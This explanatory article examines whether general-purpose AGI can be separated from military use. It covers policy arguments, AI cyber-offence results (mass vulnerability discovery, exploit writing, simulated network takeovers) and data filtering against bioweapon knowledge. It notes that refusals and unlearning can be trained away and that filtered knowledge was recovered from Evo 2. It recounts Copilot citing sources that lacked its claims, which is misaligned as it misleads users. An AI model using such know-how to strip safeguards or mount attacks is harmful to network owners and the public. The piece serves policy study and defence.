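# Whether general-purpose AGI can be kept apart from military uses

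## What it would mean to keep general AI apart from military use

Keeping general AI apart from military use would mean that armed forces and intelligence agencies do not use AI systems with very broad abilities, or at least do not set the goals of those who build them. Researchers, officials and companies disagree about whether this is possible. Some hold that a system able to do most intellectual work can also do military work, so military use will follow no matter who builds it. Others hold that a programme's purpose, access rules and deployment choices still do much to determine how the system is used. The disagreement matters most to governments considering a national project to build such a system.

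### The systems in question

Until recently, most AI programs did one job each, such as recognising images or predicting share prices. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center report by a study group at the Harvard Kennedy School, dates the change to June 2017, when Google published a paper on the transformer, a new design for the networks that learn from data. The transformer led to general-purpose models, which developers don't train for any single task. People use them for writing, coding, planning, analysis and other work. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Customers can adapt these models to particular jobs, including military ones.

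Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions vary in ways that matter here. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe define AGI as highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses human abilities "across most economically valuable work", which is a civilian standard. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a Republican congressman's proposed change to the annual US defence bill, instead defines AGI as AI that equals human experts in many domains, listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications first, followed by cyber offence. Under that wording, a system with no weapons-related ability might not count as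 AGI.

In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Most other writers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and retrain it. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Developers also train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. Because this behavior, called refusal, comes from training, someone who has the weights can try to train it away.

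A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. General-purpose models clearly meet the definition, but the export rules are hard to apply to them. Both the Arrangement and the European Union's export regulation cover software for developing weapons but leave out software "generally available to the public", and a model that anyone can subscribe to could also help a weapons designer. Lawmakers have not settled how to classify these models either. A 2023 US executive order labelled general-purpose models "dual-use" because of what they might become able to do, for instance in biological weapons development, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. The EU's AI Act does not use the label for models, and the Belfer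 Center notes that the act excludes technology intended exclusively for military use.

### Three kinds of separation

People who say that AI can or cannot be "kept apart" from the military may have quite different things in mind.

Separation of capability means the model cannot do the military task. For example, a developer might leave certain virology papers out of the training data so that the model lacks the knowledge to help design a pathogen.

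Separation of use means that armed forces and intelligence agencies do not use a model for military tasks, even though it could do them. Suppose a company sells a planning model to ambulance services but refuses to sell it to air forces, and no air force has it. The model's use is separate even if it could plan bombing raids as well as it plans ambulance routes.

Separation of direction means that military requirements do not shape what the programme builds. For example, a public laboratory might let medical researchers set its goals and give the defence ministry no say, but still sell the ministry the finished model on the same terms as everyone else.

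A programme can achieve one kind of separation without the others. The public laboratory has separation of direction but not of use. The model without the virology papers may still be very good at summarising intercepted messages. So whether general AI can be kept apart from military use may depend on the kind of separation and, for capability, on the task. Separation of capability is especially hard for AGI, because much of what a military staff does is planning, analysis, logistics and drafting, and a system that could do none of these would fall well short of most definitions of general.

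### The inevitability argument

The case that military use will come regardless has four steps:

1. Generality brings military ability. A system that can do most intellectual work can do the intellectual work of soldiers, spies and weapons designers.
2. States want that ability.
3. States can obtain it, whether they buy it, build it, copy it or take it.
4. Therefore states will put the system to military use, whoever built it and for whatever reason.

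Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known statement of the view that AGI will not be kept apart from military use in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). "Whether nominally private or not", he wrote, the AGI project "will need to be, will be, integrally a defense project". He offered this as a forecast and said he would normally oppose heavy government involvement in industry. He granted that the technology is dual-use, but answered that nuclear technology was too. He expected civilian applications to come after the danger had passed, much as Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner.

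Vaynman and Volpe offer the clearest support for the first premise. They point out that algorithms which optimise supply chains can also coordinate swarms of drones, and they call civilian and military applications of AI "virtually indistinguishable". In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reaches a similar conclusion by considering what intelligence is for. He argues that AI consists of answering questions and achieving goals, so whoever sets the questions and goals of a superintelligent system gains scientific and planning power over everyone else. That power could extend to military dominance and, in the extreme case, to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

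Recent legislation and spending support the second premise. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 sets up a Pentagon steering committee on AGI, whose duties include evaluating military applications, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The committee must also examine adversaries' efforts to develop AGI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2025). RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* advises government to look for national security uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". The Belfer Center cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. This doesn't prove that every state will want AGI for its forces, but it does show that the largest military power has started planning for AGI before it exists.

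On the third premise, the Belfer Center reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later lifted the bans, which let smaller states license models they could not afford to train. It also describes researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. The model was an ordinary commercial one, though the work was a research exercise and not a fielded weapon. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall claims that Chinese researchers have also adapted American open-source AI for military applications. Chinese law also obliges companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, and a foreign intelligence service can try to steal a model's weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI laboratories, judges that Chinese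 intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading ones.

The word "it" in the argument's third premise is ambiguous, because it could mean any AGI or a particular programme's model. If rival developers all reach AGI at about the same time, a state can obtain some AGI without obtaining that programme's model. The world would then have military AGI, but the programme's founders would still have a real choice about their own system.

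The other gap is between military use of the system and military direction of it. The four steps, if they hold, show that armed forces will use the system. Aschenbrenner's conclusion is stronger, since a project that is "integrally" a defence project is no longer directed separately from the military either. To reach it he needs further claims, which a reader could reject while accepting all four steps: that only the state can protect the weights from Chinese espionage, that company heads should not command military power, and that a dangerous early period will crowd out everything else.

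### The purpose argument

Few people on the other side deny the whole chain. They deny or weaken particular links, and different writers pick different ones.

Max (2025) disputes the first premise in *High vs. Low AGI*, arguing that the label "dual-use" hides a distinction between "low-AGI", which companies build for open commercial use, and "high-AGI", which states build for security. Max holds that the two differ by "the social and political ecosystems that produce them" as well as by function. If so, general ability is not the same in every laboratory's systems, and a commercial system may serve a military badly. This is a proposed classification, and it does not by itself show how large the difference would be or how long a determined ministry would need to close it.

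The second premise assumes that what a state wants is fixed, which may not be true. In the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and advises the leading country to avoid "overselling" AGI's military potential. States want military AGI partly because they are told that AGI is a weapon, and forecasts that a defence project is inevitable can increase that demand.

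A supplier can challenge the third premise by withholding the model or attaching conditions to its sale, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. How well this works depends on who holds the weights and what other suppliers will offer.

The most common response is to accept that some military use will come but dispute how much that settles. Vaynman and Volpe take this position, which is why both camps can quote them. They call military and civilian applications virtually indistinguishable, but add that the erosion of the boundary "is not inevitable", because policy can redraw it. Their precedent is the long-range rocket. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Military planners then put their missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the civilian space authorities stayed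 with liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavy payloads. By the 1970s an outsider could tell the two apart. For AI, they suggest separate hardware, isolated networks and verifiable digital marks in military systems.

The rocket case shows that a shared technology can carry visible signs of its purpose, but not that military and civilian uses can be kept apart, since the missiles remained weapons. It is harder to tell whether software would show such signs, because copies of a model can't be seen from above as missile silos can.

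The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026) also takes military AI as given and asks Congress to limit what the Department of Defense may do with it. Proposals like this one assume that ability, desire and access don't determine which tasks the military gives a model or who is accountable for the result.

Much therefore depends on how strongly one reads the fourth step. On a weak reading, some state will use some general-purpose model for some military purpose, which has already happened. A strong reading is that no choice by a developer or a government can change the extent, timing or kind of military use. The examples above do not establish this far bolder claim. Most of the disagreement is over positions between these two readings.

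### Why it matters for a national AGI project

People discussing a government AGI project usually compare it to the building of the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. By February 2025 the US energy secretary was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Gibbons thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy. Some people who call for state control have no interest in an arms race. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take the companies away from oligarchs, but still describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

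If a government starts an AGI project to serve medicine, science and the economy, its designers need to know what could make it drift toward weapons. If the only cause is that defence ministries run the project, civilian control would prevent the drift. A science agency would be in charge, with a civilian budget and no generals setting requirements. If the cause is the system's capability, civilian control would fail, because the science agency would build much the same model and the armed forces would ask for it once it worked. If both causes are present, civilian control would slow the drift or change its character without ending it.

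Current American plans are hard to classify as either civilian or military. The Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025, connects seventeen national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data in a research platform. The Department of Energy leads it, not the Pentagon. Yet the founding order, as quoted in the *Hamiltonian Journal*, calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department also does defence work, for which the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 includes about $41.1 billion. Harrigan's amendment would go further and have the Pentagon assess the value of leading a secure AGI project itself.

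Other governments may also doubt the project's stated purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a US national project would probably alarm other countries, which could see it as an effort to build powerful weapons. It offers two historical models, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program. An Apollo-style charter could do a lot to reassure a rival concerned with who gives the orders and who receives the product, but it may do little to reassure one that fears the capability itself.

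### The points at which separation is possible

A programme, its suppliers or its government can try to draw the line in several places:

- In training, developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model or teach it to refuse certain requests.
- Through access rules, a developer can decide which customers may use the model and cut off those who misuse it.
- In contracts, a supplier can forbid certain military uses, or a government can insist on an any-lawful-use clause, which permits everything the law allows.
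- Through custody, whoever keeps the weights and controls the computers can limit what other users are able to do with the model.
- In definitions of use, lawmakers and companies can allow some military work, such as translation or payroll, and bar other work, such as choosing targets.
- In a programme's charter, founders can commit it to civilian goals and keep defence officials out of its management.
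- By treaty, states can ban an activity according to its purpose, whatever technology it employs, a rule that arms-control lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

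## How general ability turns into military ability

The first premise of the inevitability argument is that general ability brings military ability. Computer security is a good test of this premise because breaking into networks is already military work. In the United States, one general heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. Researchers have also measured the cyber skills of general-purpose models for several years.

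### From reading code to finding flaws

Companies train their models to write software because customers pay for it. A useful programming assistant has to be able to:

1. read an unfamiliar program and follow what it does
2. notice where the program does something its author did not intend
3. run the program to check that the suspected fault is real
4. write new code that fixes the fault.

A security flaw is a fault that an outsider can take advantage of. Someone looking for one follows the same first three steps as a maintainer. At the fourth step, an intruder writes an exploit instead of a repair. An exploit is a program that uses the flaw to do something the machine's owner never allowed. A developer who teaches a model to review code thoroughly therefore also teaches it most of what it needs to find security flaws.

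In early 2026 Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model. Testers gave the model ordinary programming and debugging tools but no specialised knowledge or specific instructions. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that it found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, which are collections of code that anyone may inspect and reuse. Opus 4.6 was still poor at the intruder's version of the fourth step, and almost never produced a working exploit without help.

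### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

That changed within two months. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and released it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested it. The company placed a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. Many copies ran at once, each focusing on a different file. A final copy then checked the reports and filtered out trivial ones.

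The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library that researchers had tested very heavily. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The improvement in exploits was even larger. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This result may matter more for the inevitability argument than the counts do, because the model gave the engineers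 an ability they lacked.

Outsiders could not check much of this at the time because Anthropic withheld the details while more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. The company did pay security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is a more independent assessment, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

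Epoch AI was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of model usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

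### Did Anthropic train the skill deliberately?

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They say the skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work without supervision, and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

A rough calculation fits this account. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above trend on an index of general capability, according to Anthropic figures that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The trend rises by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of schedule in general ability. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for cyber skill is close to that, given its wide range. The comparison is loose because the two indices use different tests.

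Although Mythos Preview's cyber skills are said to have "emerged", Anthropic had deliberately trained an earlier model in some of them. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes Claude's abilities before that as byproducts of making a generally useful assistant. The company then assigned a small research team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing flaws. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploits and malware. If Anthropic carried any of this training over into later models, part of Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws came from deliberate defensive work. Its skill with exploits, which improved most clearly, would still be a byproduct.

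Neither account mentions a military requirement. Anthropic had separation of direction for these skills, but the model could still do the military task.

### The test on classified systems

US intelligence agencies soon tested the model on their own networks. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic and the agencies ran the tests together on highly sensitive and secure government systems, citing a US official who spoke on condition of anonymity. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

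Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had given a much stronger version at a hearing on 11 June. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and named General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and Cyber Command, as the source. The NSA declined to comment to the Associated Press.

After The Economist printed Warner's words, some social media users took them to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said "it would be a mistake to read that literally". Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools and under very particular conditions. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also stresses that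 the agencies were testing their own defences, and that nobody claims an outsider compromised a real system.

The official's version is safer to rely on, although it comes from a single unnamed person. Even in that version, a commercial company's general-purpose model found weaknesses in networks that the government designed to keep other states out. Max's distinction between commercial "low-AGI" and state-built "high-AGI" fits this domain poorly, because the commercial product was good enough for the security agencies to want it.

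Mythos may not be exceptional either. In a letter to the government, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", Finley reports. Open models, whose weights are published, are also catching up. They trail the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI warns that they do not show whether open models will match Mythos Preview's more recent jump.

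### Why a moderate gain can have a sharp effect

Military tasks tend to have many stages, and a failure at one stage can ruin the rest. Suppose a task takes five steps in a row and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 8%. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance is 59%. The model has become half as good again at each step and more than seven times as likely to finish the job. With longer tasks the effect is stronger:

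| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 5 steps | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

The 32-step column corresponds to a real test. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If every step were equally hard, reliability per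 step would only have to rise from about 96% to 98% to go from three successes in ten to six.

This arithmetic holds only if one mistake ends the attempt. If the model can try each step twice, 60% reliability becomes 84%, and its chance of finishing five steps rises from 8% to 42%. The simulated network allowed second tries because it had no active defenders to notice the first mistake and shut the model out, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The testers also gave the model access to the network at the start. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

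AISI has since built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls, in which the designers had planted no route for the attacker. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get from them.

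AISI also tracks the length of cyber task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

### Intelligence, planning, proteins and robots

Much military work is office work, and ordinary commercial services can already do some of it. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025), of Tampere University in Finland, questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant at length about military uses of models like itself. They then checked which of the suggested uses a developer could build with Microsoft's standard cloud services.

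The most successful use was summarising. Copilot condensed thousands of lines of dialogue from a drone operation into a coherent incident report, without any special military training. Standard services could also help with record-keeping and medical notes, and extract names and places from intelligence reports. They could play the adversary in an exercise, where a model's tendency to make things up may even help. Johansson and Riihonen concluded that forces could adopt many such uses "with very small development effort". Microsoft's service screened customers' training data for violent content, but Johansson and Riihonen expected that a military buyer could have that restriction lifted during procurement.

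Copilot did less well at planning and live operations. Its answers recommended it for wargames, then described it as unsuitable later in the same conversation. It cited sources that did not contain what it claimed, and when the researchers asked for corrections, the response was that they should do their own research. After much prompting, it generated an answer saying that it suited long-term analysis better than situations needing immediate judgement. The version tested ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, so the findings on reliability probably understate what current models can do. The researchers' practical objections are less dated. A unit in the field may lose its connection to the cloud, and a commander may not want to send secret plans to a commercial data centre.

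In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually needs specialised biology models. For each of the five targets tested, laboratory tests found evidence that some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to it. About 11% of the designs attached to their intended targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Protein design is useful for developing medicines, and a weapons programme would also want people with this skill. But specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and a protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory is far from being a drug or a weapon.

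Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at a set of robotics tasks that Anthropic employees had completed less than a year before. Armed forces that use uncrewed vehicles have an interest in this, although a robot that performs well in a company's test may not cope with mud, jamming or enemy attack.

### What general skill lacks

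Cyber operations are an unusually favourable case for the inevitability argument. The product is software, which a model can write, copy and test on a computer. Standard tools can also check automatically whether a suspected flaw is real, for the kinds of flaw that Carlini and colleagues concentrated on. Few other military tasks give such quick and certain feedback.

**Example – Defending a base against drones**

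An army that wants to protect a base from small drones can use a general-purpose model to draft a sensible defence plan in minutes. The model's knowledge of radar, flight and interception may match that of any engineer on the army's staff.

The army still needs sensors that can detect the drones, and measurements of how enemy drones appear on those sensors, which it will probably keep secret. It also needs enough interceptors and a factory that can replace them. It has to test whether the system works in rain and under jamming, and train crews to use it. The model can help with each of these, but a subscription to it does not supply them.

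Even for cyber work, a general model may need its developer's help before an agency can use it. In June 2026 the NSA was placing about six Anthropic engineers on site to make Mythos usable for intelligence work, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026). The report left open whether the agency was using the model in offensive missions. If one of the world's most skilled cyber agencies wanted the developer's staff on site, smaller services may struggle to use the model on their own.

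The best experimental evidence on the gap between knowledge and practice comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The novices had to do the work by hand, whereas the Anthropic engineers who woke up to a finished exploit could leave the whole job to the model.

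The trial does not prove that models add nothing. It tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's. With 153 participants, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants were also beginners, while a state weapons programme would employ trained scientists who already have the practical skills and might get more out of a model's advice.

### How much of the premise survives

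The premise that general ability turns into military ability holds up well for military work that people do at a computer. This has already happened in cyber operations, without developers having to intend it. The same is true of intelligence analysis and staff work, though there is more doubt about reliability and secrecy.

For weapons and operations in the physical world, the weaker claim that general ability supplies only the expertise is more accurate. A state that already has the other resources it needs, such as satellites, secret archives, test ranges and trained forces, can turn a general-purpose model into military capability much sooner than a state or group that has none of them. So "whoever builds it" is roughly right about who can create the ability, but who can use it also depends on these resources.

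## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A model learns planning and programming from nearly all of its training data. Some weapons work also needs much narrower knowledge, such as how researchers have modified particular viruses, and this appears in a fairly small number of scientific papers. A developer who wants separation of capability can try to keep that knowledge out of the model by removing the papers from the training data (data filtering), or can train the model as usual and then try to remove the knowledge (unlearning).

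### How data filtering works

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Filtering changes the collection before that stage begins:

1. Software classifies each document by how closely it deals with the unwanted subject.
2. The developer drops documents that score above a chosen threshold, and usually adds harmless ones to keep the amount of text the same.
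3. The developer trains a model from scratch on the filtered text. Researchers also train a second model on the unfiltered text for comparison.
4. Testers question both models on the unwanted subject and on general skills.

The filter has worked if the filtered model does much worse on the unwanted subject and about as well on everything else.

Classifying text is the hardest step because dangerous and harmless text can look alike. The word "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, depending on the sentence. A low threshold for removing text catches more dangerous material, but it also removes ordinary biology that students and doctors need.

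### Experiments on language models

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon by filtering its training data. The filter first checked each document for suspect terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model reviewed the rest and picked out those that really dealt with dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

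The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second check and discarded every document the list had caught. That removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless. For the final stage of training, adding the second check cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with scientific ones that had passed the check, so that the model still trained on plenty of science.

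The researchers tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder format, where the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

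The filtered models also had trouble learning the missing biology later, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of it. By this measure, filtering lasted more than ten times longer than the best safeguards that developers add after training. However, the researchers don't consider 300 million tokens a large amount. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good data, and note that the test questions and related documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost might stop an amateur, but a defence ministry could easily afford it.

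Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. The model's score on a test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin above chance. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that the result is a weak guide to how filtering would affect a stronger model.

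The same experiment showed that a filter is hard to judge in advance. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on AI-generated sample documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, sorted these most accurately. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the samples.

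In the main follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (early 2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They had good reason to think small fragments matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had picked up basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. Their models were too small to show real weapons skill, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in.

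The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents had a far weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger. But the largest model in the study had only 1.8 billion weights, and the one in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

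It is hard to know how much AI companies filter their training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has said it removed hazardous biology from the training data of a model whose weights it published. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". Some newer developers have barely started filtering for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters for personal data and adult content but leaves filtering for particular harms to future training.

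### Removing knowledge after training

A developer that filters training data has to decide what to leave out before training starts, and has to train again if it chooses badly. Unlearning avoids this by training a finished model a little more, so that dangerous topics scramble its internal processing but other topics do not.

Removing knowledge from a trained model, known as unlearning, tends to hide the knowledge more than erase it. Chen and colleagues note that existing methods struggle to remove harmful content completely without damaging useful abilities. Rathi and Radford compared a leading unlearning method with their own method of filtering training data. In their largest models, restoring the lost medical skill took about 13 times as much text after filtering as after unlearning. Anyone who can retrain a model, including a government that holds its weights, can generally undo safeguards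 that the developer added after training.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a compromise between the two methods. During training, the developer directs what the model learns from dangerous text into a separate part of the network, then removes that part afterwards. The researchers tried this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method handled labelling mistakes better than filtering did, because unlabelled biology text still mostly changed the part set aside for biology. Removing a Wikipedia subject is much easier than removing weapons knowledge from a commercial model, so the method still needs a harder test.

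### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The clearest practical use of filtering has been in Evo 2, a specialised scientific model that reads and writes DNA sequences instead of ordinary language. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, led the project. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained the model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. They planned to publish the weights, so they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals, plants and fungi.

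The exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 could not predict how mutations would affect the proteins of viruses that infect humans. When testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. Evo 2 was still competitive with the best specialised models at predicting the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins. A classifier built on it also outperformed earlier methods at assessing variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

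Most biologists lose little from this, but virologists, including those who work on vaccines, lose a lot. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a model built for virology, gives biosafety as one reason the Evo models have been of limited use in that field. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the makers of the protein model ESM3-open also filtered out viruses. But the Protein Set Transformer is itself a model of viruses, and its makers kept the viral data. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the data infect humans.

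Brixi and colleagues caution that further training for a specific task may get around their filtering of Evo 2's training data. Scale, an AI data company, has since reported that it and several research groups found harmful knowledge in Evo 2 that users could recover despite the filtering. The filtering therefore makes misuse harder but does not prove that the ability is gone.

### Looking up what the developer left out

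A modern AI agent can search the web and read what it finds, so it may not need to have learned a fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each with the summary of a paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, likewise warns that a model can find online what its developer kept out of training.

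O'Brien and colleagues' partial answer is that a model adds little if a person could easily find the same information with a search engine. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires reading hundreds of papers, working out which results to trust and combining them, because an agent saves that kind of labour. The 1,000 questions show that filtered models can still read, but each question needed only one short passage, so they do not show that the models can assemble a whole field from scattered sources.

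Rathi and Radford say that even if a model can work out the missing knowledge, it would have to reason through the subject at length, which would give monitoring software more chances to notice. This advantage lasts only while the developer runs the monitor.

None of this would delay a state weapons laboratory for long. It already has the papers, along with secret records that no public model has been trained on, and it can give both to the model. Filtering does more to stop people who have neither the documents nor the training to understand them.

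### Why the same method fails for planning and code

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on a smaller amount of toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving.

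Planning, analysis and programming are also hard to filter out, because a model learns them from all of its training data. A developer who wanted a model that could not plan an army's supplies could remove every manual on moving ammunition, but the model would still learn to schedule lorries, estimate fuel and cope with a closed bridge from texts about supermarkets and disaster relief. The developer would have to remove logistics altogether, and then a supermarket could not use the model to plan its deliveries either.

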